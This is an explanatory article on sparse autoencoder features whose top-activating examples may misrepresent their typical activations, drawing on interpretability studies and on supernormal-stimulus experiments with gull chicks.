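# Super-Stimulus Features in Sparse Autoencoders and How to Detect Them

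## Sparse autoencoder features, their labels and the idea of a super-stimulus

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to analyse the internal state of a larger one, such as a language model. It expresses that state as a sum of a few components, called features, chosen from thousands. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept a person can recognise. To identify the concept, they usually read the inputs that activate the feature most strongly and write a short label that fits them.

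That procedure assumes that the strongest inputs resemble the rest, which may be false. Biologists have known since the middle of the twentieth century that an animal can react more strongly to an exaggerated object, called a supernormal stimulus or super-stimulus, than to the natural one. If a feature's strongest inputs are super-stimuli, its label describes an exaggerated version of what the feature usually responds to. "Super-stimulus feature" is a descriptive name borrowed from biology, and interpretability research has no established category or test by that name.

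### From neurons to features

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, and each layer computes a new list. Interpreting these lists one entry, or neuron, at a time mostly fails because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

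One likely cause of mixed neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a weighted combination of neurons. This works tolerably well when few concepts are present at once. But Bricken and colleagues show that neurons can also become mixed without superposition. A model with a single on-off neuron might face four equally common situations, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the token with certainty on A and splits its probability evenly among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the mixed neuron.

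An SAE looks for the directions instead. Its encoder computes one number per feature. For an internal state h, a feature with detecting direction w and offset b has the activation

a = ReLU(w · h + b)

where the dot product w · h measures how far the state extends along w, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The feature is silent until the state lies far enough along w, and beyond that point the activation rises in a straight line. The decoder then rebuilds the state as a weighted sum,

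ĥ = c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

where dᵢ is the direction that feature i writes back and c is a constant. Many SAEs subtract c from h before encoding, among them the one in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of robot-control models. Multiplying out the brackets turns that subtraction into a change in b, so the formula keeps its form.

Training pushes ĥ towards h while keeping most activations at zero. Bricken and colleagues encouraged this sparsity with a penalty on the sum of the activations. The robot study used a top-K rule, which keeps only the K largest activations (64 of 2,048 in this case).

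No term in this objective rewards a match with human concepts. A match is expected because, if the model stores many concepts as directions and few of them are present on any token, a code that rebuilds the state from few active units should tend to find those directions. This argument is reasonable but incomplete. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, warns against treating the result as the one true set of features and adds that a low training loss does not by itself make features interpretable. Bricken and colleagues are agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

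### How a feature's activations are spread

A feature's activation is zero on almost every token. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 6,144 features on a model that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech, and allowed 8 features to be active per token. Each feature in that SAE is therefore active on one token in 768 on average, though individual features can be active far more or far less often. The non-zero activations are typically weak, with a few strong ones.

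Researchers who want to look beyond the few strongest activations often sort all of a feature's non-zero activations by size and divide them into deciles, ten groups of equal count. On 7.68 million tokens, the average feature above would fire 10,000 times, so each decile would hold 1,000 activations. A list of the top 20 examples would cover only the strongest 0.2 percent of the feature's activations.

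Grouping activations by value gives different groups from grouping them by rank. If a feature's activations run from 0 to 8 and most lie below 2, the band from 2 to 4 is low on the scale but high in the ranking. The distribution also depends on whether it counts tokens or articles. The tool that Kerrigan and colleagues built uses the highest activation in each article for its histograms, which shifts the whole distribution upwards compared with counting tokens.

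### How researchers label a feature

In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) describe the common way to label a feature, which is to collect dataset examples on which it fires and ask a language model for a label that covers them all. Labelling is hard to do by hand, since the SAE they map has 16,384 features. The examples are very often the ones that activate the feature most strongly, though some researchers dispute this choice. Kerrigan and colleagues' tool shows the highest activations by default. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), which applies SAEs to images, states the underlying assumption that a feature is strongly associated with a concept that keeps recurring among its top images. The top images for one of its features shared a white throat and black eyes.

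Researchers usually then score the label, typically by giving a second model the label and a mix of texts and asking it to pick out the texts on which the feature fires. If the activating texts in the mix are again the ones that activate the feature most strongly, a label that fits only those texts can still score well.

Specificity and sensitivity measure different ways a label can be wrong. A feature's specificity is how reliably the labelled concept is present when the feature fires. Statisticians would call this precision. Work on scoring labels also uses "specificity" for how reliably a label rejects text on which the feature does not fire. A feature's sensitivity is how reliably it fires when the concept is present. A label's sensitivity is the share of activating texts that a reader can recognise from the label.

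A feature can score high on interpretability and low on sensitivity, or the reverse. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) measured sensitivity by testing features on newly generated passages meant to activate them. Eight features had an automated interpretability score above 0.9 and a sensitivity of zero, though three of those zeros may be artifacts of the test, because the passages began with the triggering text. A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that a feature tracks the whole concept its label names. Other features had a sensitivity of at least 0.8 but interpretability scores of 0.6 or less, and these still tended to make sense to a human reader.

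Kerrigan and colleagues asked five doctoral students to explore the news classifier, and several wanted to see whole articles instead of short excerpts. Pasting an excerpt back into the tool did not always reproduce the activation, because text outside the excerpt can influence it.

### Supernormal stimuli in animals

The biological idea grew out of research on what triggers instinctive reactions. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, argued that innate behaviour depends on a few "sign stimuli" and that most of the scene has no effect. A territorial English robin will attack a bare tuft of red feathers but not a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast. Where several sign stimuli matter, their effects add up, and the strength of the reaction depends on the total, whichever stimuli supplied it. Tinbergen called this heterogeneous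 summation and drew it as a stack of contributions that must reach a threshold. An SAE encoder similarly adds up weighted contributions and outputs zero below a cut-off. The resemblance is only formal, but it shows why a stimulus can produce a high total without being a good example of its kind.

The best-known case is the herring gull. Adults have a yellow bill with a red patch, and chicks peck at it to make the parent bring up food. In 1950 Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck reported that chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip, which looked quite unlike an adult's head.

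One of Tinbergen's gull experiments tested the colour of the patch on an otherwise normal bill. The original data showed that chicks preferred black, although textbooks cite the experiment as evidence that they prefer red. Tinbergen later attributed the result to having shown the red model more often than the others, and adjusted the figures. ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, repeated the experiment and found that chicks preferred red when they saw all the models equally often, but not when they saw red more often, apparently because they tired of it. Tinbergen's correction was therefore about right, although he never ran the experiment he later described. An essay by ten Cate traces how the published accounts drifted from the data over the years. Machteld (2013), ten Cate's former doctoral student, reproduces its abstract.

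Tinbergen and Perdeck did no statistical test on the rod, but Ross-Smith (2009) did one in a closely related species, reported in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*. Chicks pecked the rod 21.7 times in 30 seconds and a model of a normal head 17.1 times. Ross-Smith then added the rod's properties to the model head one at a time.

| Model shown to chicks | Pecks per 30 seconds | Gain over the normal head |
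|---|---|---|
| Normal head | 10.4 | |
| Head with thin bill | 10.5 | 0.1 |
| Head with long bill | 11.1 | 0.6 |
| Head with red bill | 13.9 | 3.5 |
| Head with three white stripes | 17.1 | 6.7 |
| Rod with all four properties | 20.9 | 10.5 |

The four separate gains sum to about 11, very close to the rod's own gain, as heterogeneous summation predicts. The largest gain comes from the stripes, and no large white-headed gull has white stripes on its bill, so exaggeration of the natural object explains only part of the rod's effect. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant*, a 2015 paper on jellyfish lures, gives the usual short definition of supernormal stimuli as exaggerated versions of the signals that provoke natural responses. The striped rod fits that definition rather loosely.

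The effect also depends on which other models are in the experiment. In a further experiment, most of the models shared at least three of the rod's properties. The normal head drew 20.1 pecks and the rod 22.0, a difference that chance could easily explain. Ross-Smith suggests that presenting so many attractive models had raised pecking in general.

Researchers have not settled why the rod draws pecks. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought it resembled the parent's bill seen from below, but a model built to give that view drew no more pecks than the ordinary head. Ross-Smith leans towards the explanation that the rod resembles food, since worms are thin, reddish and ringed, but she could not rule out that the response is a by-product of the chick's nervous system. If the food explanation is right, the rod is not an exaggerated bill, and the chick's pecking is directed at two different targets. Similarly,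 an SAE feature's strongest inputs might belong to a second concept rather than to an exaggerated version of the first.

Experimenters made the rod, whereas a feature's top examples come from ordinary data. Inputs that researchers optimise to maximise a feature's activation are more like the rod. But super-stimuli may also occur in nature. A cuckoo chick's big, colourful gape and intense begging calls seem to stimulate its foster parents more than their own young do, though the evidence is disputed.

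### Core, tail and the ways they can differ

Testing whether a feature has this problem requires comparing two bands of its activations. The core is the bulk of the non-zero activations on ordinary data, such as those from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The tail is the strongest activations, such as the top 1 percent or the top 20 examples. These cutoffs are conventions, and changing them can change the result, so any claim about either band should include them.

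A core-tail mismatch exists when one concept fits the core and another fits the tail. The more familiar form is narrowing, in which the tail is a special case of a broader core concept. A label drawn from the tail then fits the top examples but is too narrow for the rest. Someone who relies on that label will underestimate how often the feature fires, but will still be right about the kind of thing it responds to.

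Shift is the strict super-stimulus case, in which the tail holds exaggerated or atypical inputs that the core concept does not describe. For example, a feature might ordinarily fire on apologies in letters, while its twenty strongest examples are corrupted web pages that repeat the word "sorry" forty times without anyone apologising. A label such as "repeated words" would fit every top example but be wrong for nearly all the text that activates the feature.

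Sometimes the weak activations share no concept. Kerrigan and colleagues note that low activations tend to be noisier and less important than high ones. In such cases, a label based on the strongest activations is the best available, and its only flaw is that its specificity falls as the activation falls. Distinguishing this noise from narrowing takes some care, because a vague enough concept will seem to fit any handful of texts.

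Five of the six strongest examples displayed for one feature of the news classifier mention atomic bombs or nuclear arms. The tool's developers also displayed six examples with activations between 1.58 and 2.02, on a scale marked up to 3, and interpreted these as international conflict more broadly. They include troops for Afghanistan and Iraq, an attack reported by Israeli media and a threat from Pakistan. The feature seems to narrow as activation increases, since nuclear weapons are one topic within international conflict. But two of the six weaker examples, on autonomous states and on a prime minister's return to politics, are hardly about conflict. All six come from World articles, so the weaker activations are probably not random across the dataset, but six excerpts are too few to show whether they differ from a random draw of World articles.

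The second feature's top examples all concern the Space Shuttle. In a weaker band, between 1.94 and 2.82 on a scale marked up to 8, it fires on the private craft SpaceShipOne, a probe flying past Venus, the Huygens probe to Saturn's moon Titan, "shuttled" used as a verb, "uss enterprise" and Star Trek fans. Kerrigan and colleagues take the Enterprise here to be the aircraft carrier, which would mean the feature partly follows the words "shuttle" and "enterprise" in any context. But the excerpt's wording, "like something from" the ship, suits the starship of the television series at least as well. If it is the starship, only the verb is unrelated to real or fictional spacecraft, and "spacecraft" describes most of the weaker band.

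Both sets of weaker examples come from bands of activation value, not percentile, so they show that the subject changes with activation strength but not what share of each feature's activations falls on either side of the change. Kerrigan and colleagues say it is common for top activations to be focused and lower ones less so, but they give no count. Neither feature is a case of shift, since a report on the shuttle Atlantis, for instance, is ordinary text about spacecraft.

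## Why a feature's strongest inputs can differ from its ordinary ones

An SAE's encoder adds up weighted contributions, so a feature's top example is the input with the largest total. That total can come from a moderate amount of the usual concept plus a lot of something else.

### A worked example

Take an invented model with one direction, c, for contracts and another, r, for archaic wording. Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. A feature's encoder reads c + 0.4r and has a threshold of 1. If a text's state extends x along c and y along r, the activation is

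a = ReLU(x + 0.4y − 1)

| Text | Contract content (x) | Archaic wording (y) | Activation | Cosine with the detecting direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| Archaic contract | 2 | 3 | 2.2 | 0.82 |
| Parody of a contract | 1.5 | 6 | 2.9 | 0.59 |
| Archaic poem | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.37 |

The parody activates the feature most strongly, although it has less contract content than the ordinary contract. Archaic wording accounts for 2.4 of the parody's 3.9 points before the threshold. Enough archaic wording can activate the feature on its own. The poem's activation is zero, but a poem as archaic as the parody would score 1.4, more than the ordinary contract.

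With the same encoder, this feature can show either narrowing or shift, depending on the dataset. If the data contain no parodies, the top examples are archaic contracts, a special case of contracts, so the feature shows narrowing. If the data contain enough parodies to fill the list of top examples, it shows shift.

Among the three contract-like texts, the values in the table's last column fall as the activations rise. Before the offset is applied, an activation is the product of the state's length, the detecting direction's length, and the cosine of the angle between them. The parody's state is less closely aligned with the detecting direction than the ordinary contract's, but its activation is higher because the state is about three times as long.

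A property with a small weight can also contribute most to a feature's highest scores if the property varies widely. Suppose contract content and archaic wording are independent and normally distributed, and archaic wording has a weight of 0.4. If both have the same spread, archaic wording accounts on average for 14 percent of the amount by which a high-scoring text exceeds the mean score. If archaic wording has three times the spread of contract content, it accounts for 59 percent.

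All this assumes that the encoder responds to some archaic wording. An SAE can learn such an encoder during training. Some features have odd top examples for other reasons.

### Mixing of correlated concepts

Developers training an SAE have to choose how many features should be active per token on average, and they usually treat this number as a trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that the number has a correct value, and that an SAE with too few active features mixes correlated concepts.

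The contract example shows why mixing reduces error. Suppose that only one feature may fire on each contract, always at the same strength, and that 40 percent of contracts contain one unit of archaic wording. If the feature writes back c alone, it misses the archaic wording, and the average squared error is 0.40. If it writes back c + 0.4r, it is off by 0.4 on the modern contracts and by 0.6 on the archaic ones, and the average squared error falls to 0.24. No other weight on r gives a lower error, so training moves the feature towards this mixture.

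Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the idea on artificial states built from five known concepts at right angles to one another. Each concept was present 40 percent of the time, so inputs contained two on average, and the fifth concept tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with two active features per input recovered all five concepts exactly. An SAE with an average of 1.8 did not, even though its training started from the correct solution. Its features for the first four concepts each took on some of the fifth. When the fifth concept instead tended to be absent when the others were present, those four features took on a negative amount of it.

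A larger test had 50 concepts, with 11 present on average. In an SAE limited to 5 active features, every feature mixed concepts. Its mean squared error was still only 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct features and the same limit. By reconstruction error, the usual measure, the wrong features therefore look better than the correct ones. An SAE with 18 active features also mixed concepts, but many of its features were still correct.

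The SAE causes the mixing in these tests, because the concepts are separate by construction. In real language models, the true concepts aren't known in advance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on two small models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, and measured how well a handful of features could classify text in more than 100 tasks. Performance peaked near 200 active features per token. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100, so mixing may be common, but the best number isn't always 200. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) had found in *A is for Absorption* that, in public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, features for a word's first letter were cleanest at between 25 and 100 active features per token. The best number may even differ between features of the same SAE. At 750 active features per token, some features seemed to become purer while others became more mixed.

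*Sparse but Wrong* does not discuss top examples, so the link to super-stimuli is an inference. The paper's tests compared features' decoder directions, whereas the encoder determines how inputs rank. But when a feature fires alone, the activation that minimizes reconstruction error is the length of the state's projection onto that feature's decoder direction, so the encoder should pick up much the same mixture.

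If it does, the top examples usually narrow. Correlated concepts tend to occur together, so the texts with the highest totals mostly contain plenty of both, like the archaic contract. A shift requires texts in which the second concept is extreme and the first is weak. Correlation makes such texts rare, but 20 are enough to fill a list of 20 top examples. Negative mixing should cause a milder narrowing, because it lowers the score of any text that also contains the unwanted concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe a French poetry feature with a negative component for Harry Potter. An essay on both subjects would then be less likely to appear among the top examples than an equally good essay on the poetry alone.

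### Absorption by more specific features

A feature can also fail to activate on some of its most typical inputs. This happens when one concept implies another, as being the word "short" implies starting with S. An SAE could represent both concepts with two active features, one for the word and one for its first letter. But it can use just one if the "short" feature reconstructs both concepts, which leaves the first-letter feature inactive. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

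Their proof that training rewards absorption uses two perpendicular unit vectors, g for the direction "starts with S" and s for the direction "short". The degree of absorption is δ, which lies between 0 and 1.

- The general feature reads g − δs and writes back g.
- The specific feature reads s and writes back s + δg.

The state for "short" is g + s. On this state, the general feature has activation 1 − δ and the specific feature has activation 1. Together they reconstruct (1 − δ)g + (s + δg), which equals g + s for any δ. Their activations sum to 2 − δ, so a sparsity penalty on that sum pushes δ towards 1, where the general feature does not fire on "short". On other S-words, only the general feature fires and δ makes no difference.

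As the proof predicts, an SAE trained on four artificial concepts recovered all four when they occurred independently, but showed absorption when one of them occurred only alongside another.

In a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 out of 1. It did not fire on "short", but a feature specific to that word did. Setting the "short" feature to zero damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other feature. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. The "short" feature evidently carried the first-letter information in place of the general one. A simple linear classifier trained on the model's activations handled "short" correctly, so the model did represent its first letter and the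 gap came from the SAE.

Absorption appeared in all of the several hundred SAEs tested, and was more frequent in wider and sparser ones. The true rate is probably higher than the measured one, because the measure counts a case only if the general feature doesn't activate at all and a single other feature clearly dominates. The obvious remedy is to allow more active features, but the later work on sparsity found that too many also lead to mixing.

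Partial absorption matters more for comparing core and tail. The general feature no longer turned off completely in the presence of the specific concept once the general concept varied in strength. It fired at 1.00 on the general concept alone and at 0.22 when both concepts were present at the same strength. In another variant, where the specific concept occurred without the general one 5 percent of the time, the general feature fired at 0.67 when both were present. A low activation in these cases means that another feature already accounts for most of the concept, not that the input is a poor example of it.

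The likely effect on top examples is again an inference. Words with a feature of their own would activate the "starts with S" feature weakly or not at all, so its top examples would be the remaining S-words. This could amount to narrowing if the remaining words have something else in common, such as being rare, and the label mentions it. More often the label would be too broad, since "starts with S" covers "short" and the feature does not. Neither case is shift, because all the top examples do start with S. Chanin and colleagues warn that top examples may mislead, but they are concerned with the cases a feature misses, not with exaggerated ones.

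### Interference between overlapping directions

A model in superposition represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts' directions cannot all be at right angles. GPT-2's state has 768 dimensions, and two random unit vectors in that space typically have a dot product of about ±1/√768, or ±0.036. An unrelated concept with an overlap of +0.036 adds 0.036 to a feature's total for each unit of the concept's strength. Several such concepts together might lift the total just above the threshold, but a single one would have to be 28 units strong to match one unit of the feature's own concept. This ordinary interference should therefore add noise to the weak activations and have little effect on the strongest ones.

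A feature's weak activations can include noise that its strongest ones lack. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined a feature in a two-layer model that fires when "board" is likely to come next because it followed the same token earlier in the text. Strong activations agreed with a simple rule they wrote to detect this repetition, but many weak ones did not. They also traced the feature's activation back to earlier tokens. Tokens of "board" explained most of its variance overall, and over 99.9 percent among activations above 5. For a second feature, which fires in questions beginning with "Which", the share explained by the word "Which" rose from over 50 percent overall to over 95 percent among activations above 2.

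Interference is one of three explanations that Kissane and colleagues offer for the misfires of the "board" feature, and they did not test the explanations against each other. Some apparent misfires were loose repetitions that the rule was too crude to catch. The SAE was also small, with about 16,000 features for a model whose vocabulary alone has 50,000 tokens. A concept without its own feature may show up as weak activity in several other features. Unlike interference, which would be a property of the model, a shortage of features is a limitation of the SAE. The weak examples from the news classifier that Kerrigan and colleagues studied do not distinguish between these causes either.

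### Massive activations in one direction

A strong enough direction can produce some of a feature's highest activations even if it is unrelated to what the feature usually represents, and many language models have such a direction. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the origin of massive activations, which are entries in the hidden state that appear on only a few tokens and are often several orders of magnitude larger than usual. The model itself produces them, and the tokens that carry them attract attention from other tokens largely regardless of the text.

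Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 64 active features per token on the middle layers of ten language models. Because of massive activations, a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the state. In GPT-2, 1.4 percent of tokens had exceptionally long states. On those tokens, about 63 of the 64 active features wrote at least partly along the dominant direction (absolute cosine of 0.1 or more), compared with about 3 on ordinary tokens. Pythia-1.4B had similar figures, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the ordinary tokens had 27 such features.

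Unusually long states can fill a feature's list of top examples even if its encoder has a cosine of only 0.1 with them. At two layers of another model, Qwen3-8B, about 0.8 percent of tokens had states more than 20 times as long as the median. At a cosine of 0.1, such a state would give the feature at least twice the total that a state of median length would give by pointing exactly along the encoder. The feature's top examples would then be these few tokens, whatever the text around them was about. That would be a case of shift, although the tail would hold inputs unrelated to the core concept rather than exaggerated versions of it.

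This is also an inference, because Delisle and Tan rank features by how much worse the model's predictions get when they remove the feature, and they do not examine top examples as such. Their closest evidence is a test of labels. One language model wrote a label for each feature, using up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of its non-zero activations. Another then used the label to predict which texts activate the feature. Guessing would score 0.5. In GPT-2, the 100 features whose removal did the most damage scored 0.47, against 0.75 for 100 random features. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the data before training, the score for the features whose removal did the most damage rose to 0.73.

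The size of this improvement depends heavily on the set-up. When the two language models swapped roles, the score rose only from 0.665 to 0.715, and in Llama-3.1-8B it fell under both arrangements. The low scores also do not show that top examples misled anyone, since the labels drew on the whole range of activations. It is at least as likely that no short label fits these features.

The massive activations come from the model, but the SAE's training objective affects how its features represent them. A top-K rule limits how many features are active, but not how strongly they activate. Two features can therefore reconstruct the dominant direction even if neither is aligned with it, provided their perpendicular components cancel. If each makes an angle θ with that direction, reconstructing a component of size a takes a total activation of a/cos θ. At a cosine of 0.1, this is ten times the already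 very large activation that one aligned feature would need. Many such arrangements work equally well, and separate training runs find different ones. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most damaging features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of a random 50.

A penalty on the size of activations discourages these arrangements. Adding one raised the share of the top 50 features that recur between runs from 6 to 95 percent, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. But the number of features moderately aligned with the dominant direction also grew, from 65 to about 1,300, so the penalty may well leave more features open to massive activations.

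Filtering out certain tokens is a simpler precaution, but how well it works varies by model. Several public SAEs leave out the start-of-text token. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports that this token can strongly activate features whose labels describe something else. Delisle and Tan found that skipping the first position cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share remained at 99.7 percent, because massive activations also occur later in the text.

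Filters can also cause trouble if researchers apply them only during training. The developers of Qwen Scope, a set of public SAEs, removed extremely long states from the training data. When Delisle and Tan ran one of these SAEs on unfiltered text, its squared error slightly exceeded the variance of the data. Without the longest 0.8 percent of states, the error was 24 percent of the variance. Anyone who collects top examples for such an SAE from unfiltered text risks getting only the kinds of inputs that were excluded from training.

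In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that fire on a large share of tokens and found that many reflect signals the model uses, such as a token's position or part of speech. One class they identify reconstructs principal components, the directions along which the model's state varies most. A feature of this kind can be faithful to the model even if its top examples have no subject in common.

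## The view that the strongest activations show what a feature means

Researchers who label features from their top examples have evidence for doing so, even though mixing, absorption and massive activations can all make those examples unusual. They find that the labelled concept is more reliably present when a feature fires more strongly, and that strong activations on that concept make up most of the feature's total activity. They also hold that strong activations affect the model's output most. If they are right, weak activations are mostly noise or loosely related material, and a label broadened to cover them would describe the feature less well.

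### The Arabic-script feature

The clearest measurements come from a feature for Arabic script, which Bricken and colleagues found in a 4,096-feature SAE trained on a one-layer language model. Arabic characters occupy known blocks of Unicode, the standard numbering of characters, so a program can score a piece of text by how much more likely it is to occur in Arabic script than in the dataset as a whole, without anyone having to judge whether the concept is present.

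Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature fires. Its share is 25 percent among tokens that barely activate the feature and 98 percent among tokens with an activation above 5. Even 25 percent is about 190 times Arabic's share of the training data. A label based on the strongest examples is therefore still informative about the weakest ones, although it is wrong for three in four of them.

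Bricken and colleagues also trained a second model that differed only in its random starting point, and trained a second SAE on that model. This SAE had a very similar feature, whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first. The second feature was more specific to Arabic at activations between 0 and 1, so some of the non-Arabic text that weakly activates the first feature may be an accident of training rather than part of what the feature represents.

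The scoring program can also count correct weak activations as errors. Another feature fires on DNA sequences, which are long strings of the letters A, T, C and G. All ten randomly chosen examples above an activation of 6 were DNA. At lower activations the program often found no DNA, but it misses sequences that contain spaces, punctuation or gaps, so some of the apparent errors are probably correct responses.

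Bricken and colleagues acknowledge picking these features because they were easy to analyse. Most concepts have no fixed set of characters, and their boundaries are much less clear.

### Weighting examples by activation

An ordinary histogram counts every token equally, so a feature's many weak activations dominate it. An expected-value plot, which Bricken and colleagues borrow from earlier work, weights each token by its activation.

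Suppose a feature fires at 0.5 on 900 tokens, a quarter of them Arabic, and at 6 on another 100 tokens, 98 of them Arabic. Arabic then makes up 32 percent of the tokens but 67 percent of the total activation. Most of the real feature's total activation also came from Arabic text.

The decoder also weights features by their activations, so a token's weight in the plot is the amount the feature adds to the reconstruction on that token. The plot therefore shows where a feature's total contribution comes from, while the histogram shows what the feature usually fires on.

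The expected-value plot cannot show whether the strongest inputs are typical, because it gives them extra weight either way. In the invented example of contracts and archaic wording, one parody with an activation of 2.9 would count for almost as much as three ordinary contracts. For a feature with shift, the plot would make the exaggerated inputs look more representative than the histogram does.

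### Rating the features of Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used a language model to judge features for concepts that a simple program cannot detect. They trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus then rated, from 0 to 3, how well each feature's label fit text on which the feature had fired.

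| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The label is irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | The label is only vaguely related, or fits text far from the activating words |
| 2 | The label is loosely related to the activating words, or fits the text near them |
| 3 | The label cleanly identifies the activating words |

The test covered about 1,000 activations for each of four features, labeled Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Strong activations of all four fitted their labels very well, and the fit worsened as the activations weakened. The bridge feature's strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, while its weaker ones were also on references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

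Templeton and colleagues give several possible reasons for the decline and do not choose between them:

- The model may use the strength of an activation to represent its confidence that the concept is present.
- The feature may respond strongly to central examples of a concept and weakly to related ideas.
- The SAE may separate features imperfectly.
- Overlapping directions in the model may interfere with one another.
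- The label may be slightly wrong, in a way that shows mainly at low activations.

Labelling a feature from its strongest activations would be a mistake only if it produced a wrong label. If weak activations reflect doubt, loose association or error, the strong ones are a better guide to what the feature means.

The bridge feature's weaker examples could equally come from a feature for the bridge that also responds a little to similar things, or from a feature for landmarks in general whose top examples are narrower than the rest. The ratings cannot distinguish these possibilities because Opus judged the text only against the bridge label. The weaker examples do not look like interference, which should bring in unrelated text as well as landmarks.

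The transit feature raises the same difficulty. It fires strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes, and weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for mechanical parts. Templeton and colleagues cite the through-holes as a sign that weak activations keep some connection to the label. But the feature might instead represent ways through something, with transport as the most common case.

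The bridge label has support beyond the examples that suggested it. The feature had the highest average activation of any feature on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It also fired on images of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. When Templeton and colleagues set the feature to ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This confirms a link with the bridge, but it is weak evidence of what the feature does at ordinary strength, because the setting is far above even the tail.

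Templeton and colleagues deliberately chose all four features, which had straightforward interpretations. They also rated a random selection of features and found them more specific than neurons from the preceding layer. This is evidence that SAE features are easier to label than neurons, but the ratings do not compare a feature's tail with its core.

### A feature that predicts a repeated "board"

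Stronger evidence for a label comes from trying to disprove it. Kissane and colleagues did this with their "board" feature, which fires, for example, when "black" appears again after "blackboard". They found the feature using an SAE trained on the output of an attention layer, the part of a model that moves information between tokens.

They first tested whether the feature detected repetition in general. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, it fired only where "board" came next. They then tested whether it fired whenever the model predicted "board". It did not fire in a sentence about fingernails on a chalkboard that stopped after "chalk", although the model gave "board" a high probability. When they added an earlier "chalkboard" to the sentence, the feature fired.

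Many of the feature's weak activations still occurred on text that did not meet Kissane and colleagues' rule for detecting such repetitions. Interference, a small SAE or a crude rule could explain these activations, so they don't necessarily mean the feature needs a different label. An expected-value plot showed that most of the feature's total activation came from real repetitions.

The label also matches what the feature does across its whole activation range. Kissane and colleagues removed the feature wherever it fired in 10 million tokens and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. Cases where "board" was the next token accounted for 82 percent of the decline.

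The feature rarely failed to activate where the rule applied. Kissane and colleagues found 68 such places in a million tokens. They checked all 68 by hand and concluded that "board" was clearly not the right prediction there, often because the earlier text pointed more strongly to another token, so the feature was more accurate than the rule in these places.

The same SAE contains many features of this type for other tokens. Of 586 candidates that relied mainly on the same part of the attention layer, 450 passed an automatic test for this behaviour, compared with 3 of 500 other features. However, a concept this precise is an easy case for the view, because the top examples have little room to exaggerate it. There is more room with concepts that come in degrees, such as sarcasm or danger.

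### How attention can lengthen the tail

The evidence so far comes from taking a feature and testing whether a label fits it. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025; revised May 2026) instead starts with a known concept and examines which activations best detect it.

They represent the concept as a direction v in the model's internal state. A token's activation for the concept is the dot product of v with the token's state, as in an SAE encoder but without the threshold. In most experiments they find v using human labels, for example by training a linear classifier to separate tokens that belong to the concept from those that do not.

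Most tokens that belong to a concept are hard to tell from the background. In OpenSurfaces, a collection of photographs labelled by material, only about 40 percent of concept tokens exceeded the 98th percentile of background tokens, even at the best layer. A small number stood out much more clearly, and Goldberg and colleagues call these SuperActivators.

Their explanation involves attention heads, the units that decide which other tokens a token takes information from. They consider a head that uses the concept to choose those tokens and then adds more of the same concept to the receiving token. If token i has activation sᵢ, its new activation is

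sᵢ′ = sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ

where αᵢⱼ is the attention that token i pays to token j. These weights are proportional to exp(γ sᵢ sⱼ) and sum to 1. The positive constants γ and λ set how strongly the concept guides attention and how strongly the head writes it back.

Goldberg and colleagues prove that such a head widens the gap Δ between the activations of any two tokens that differ:

Δ′ = (1 + λγV) Δ

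Here V is the variance of all the tokens' activations, weighted by attention and averaged over the range between the two tokens. It is positive whenever the activations are not all equal, so every gap grows and the order of the tokens stays the same.

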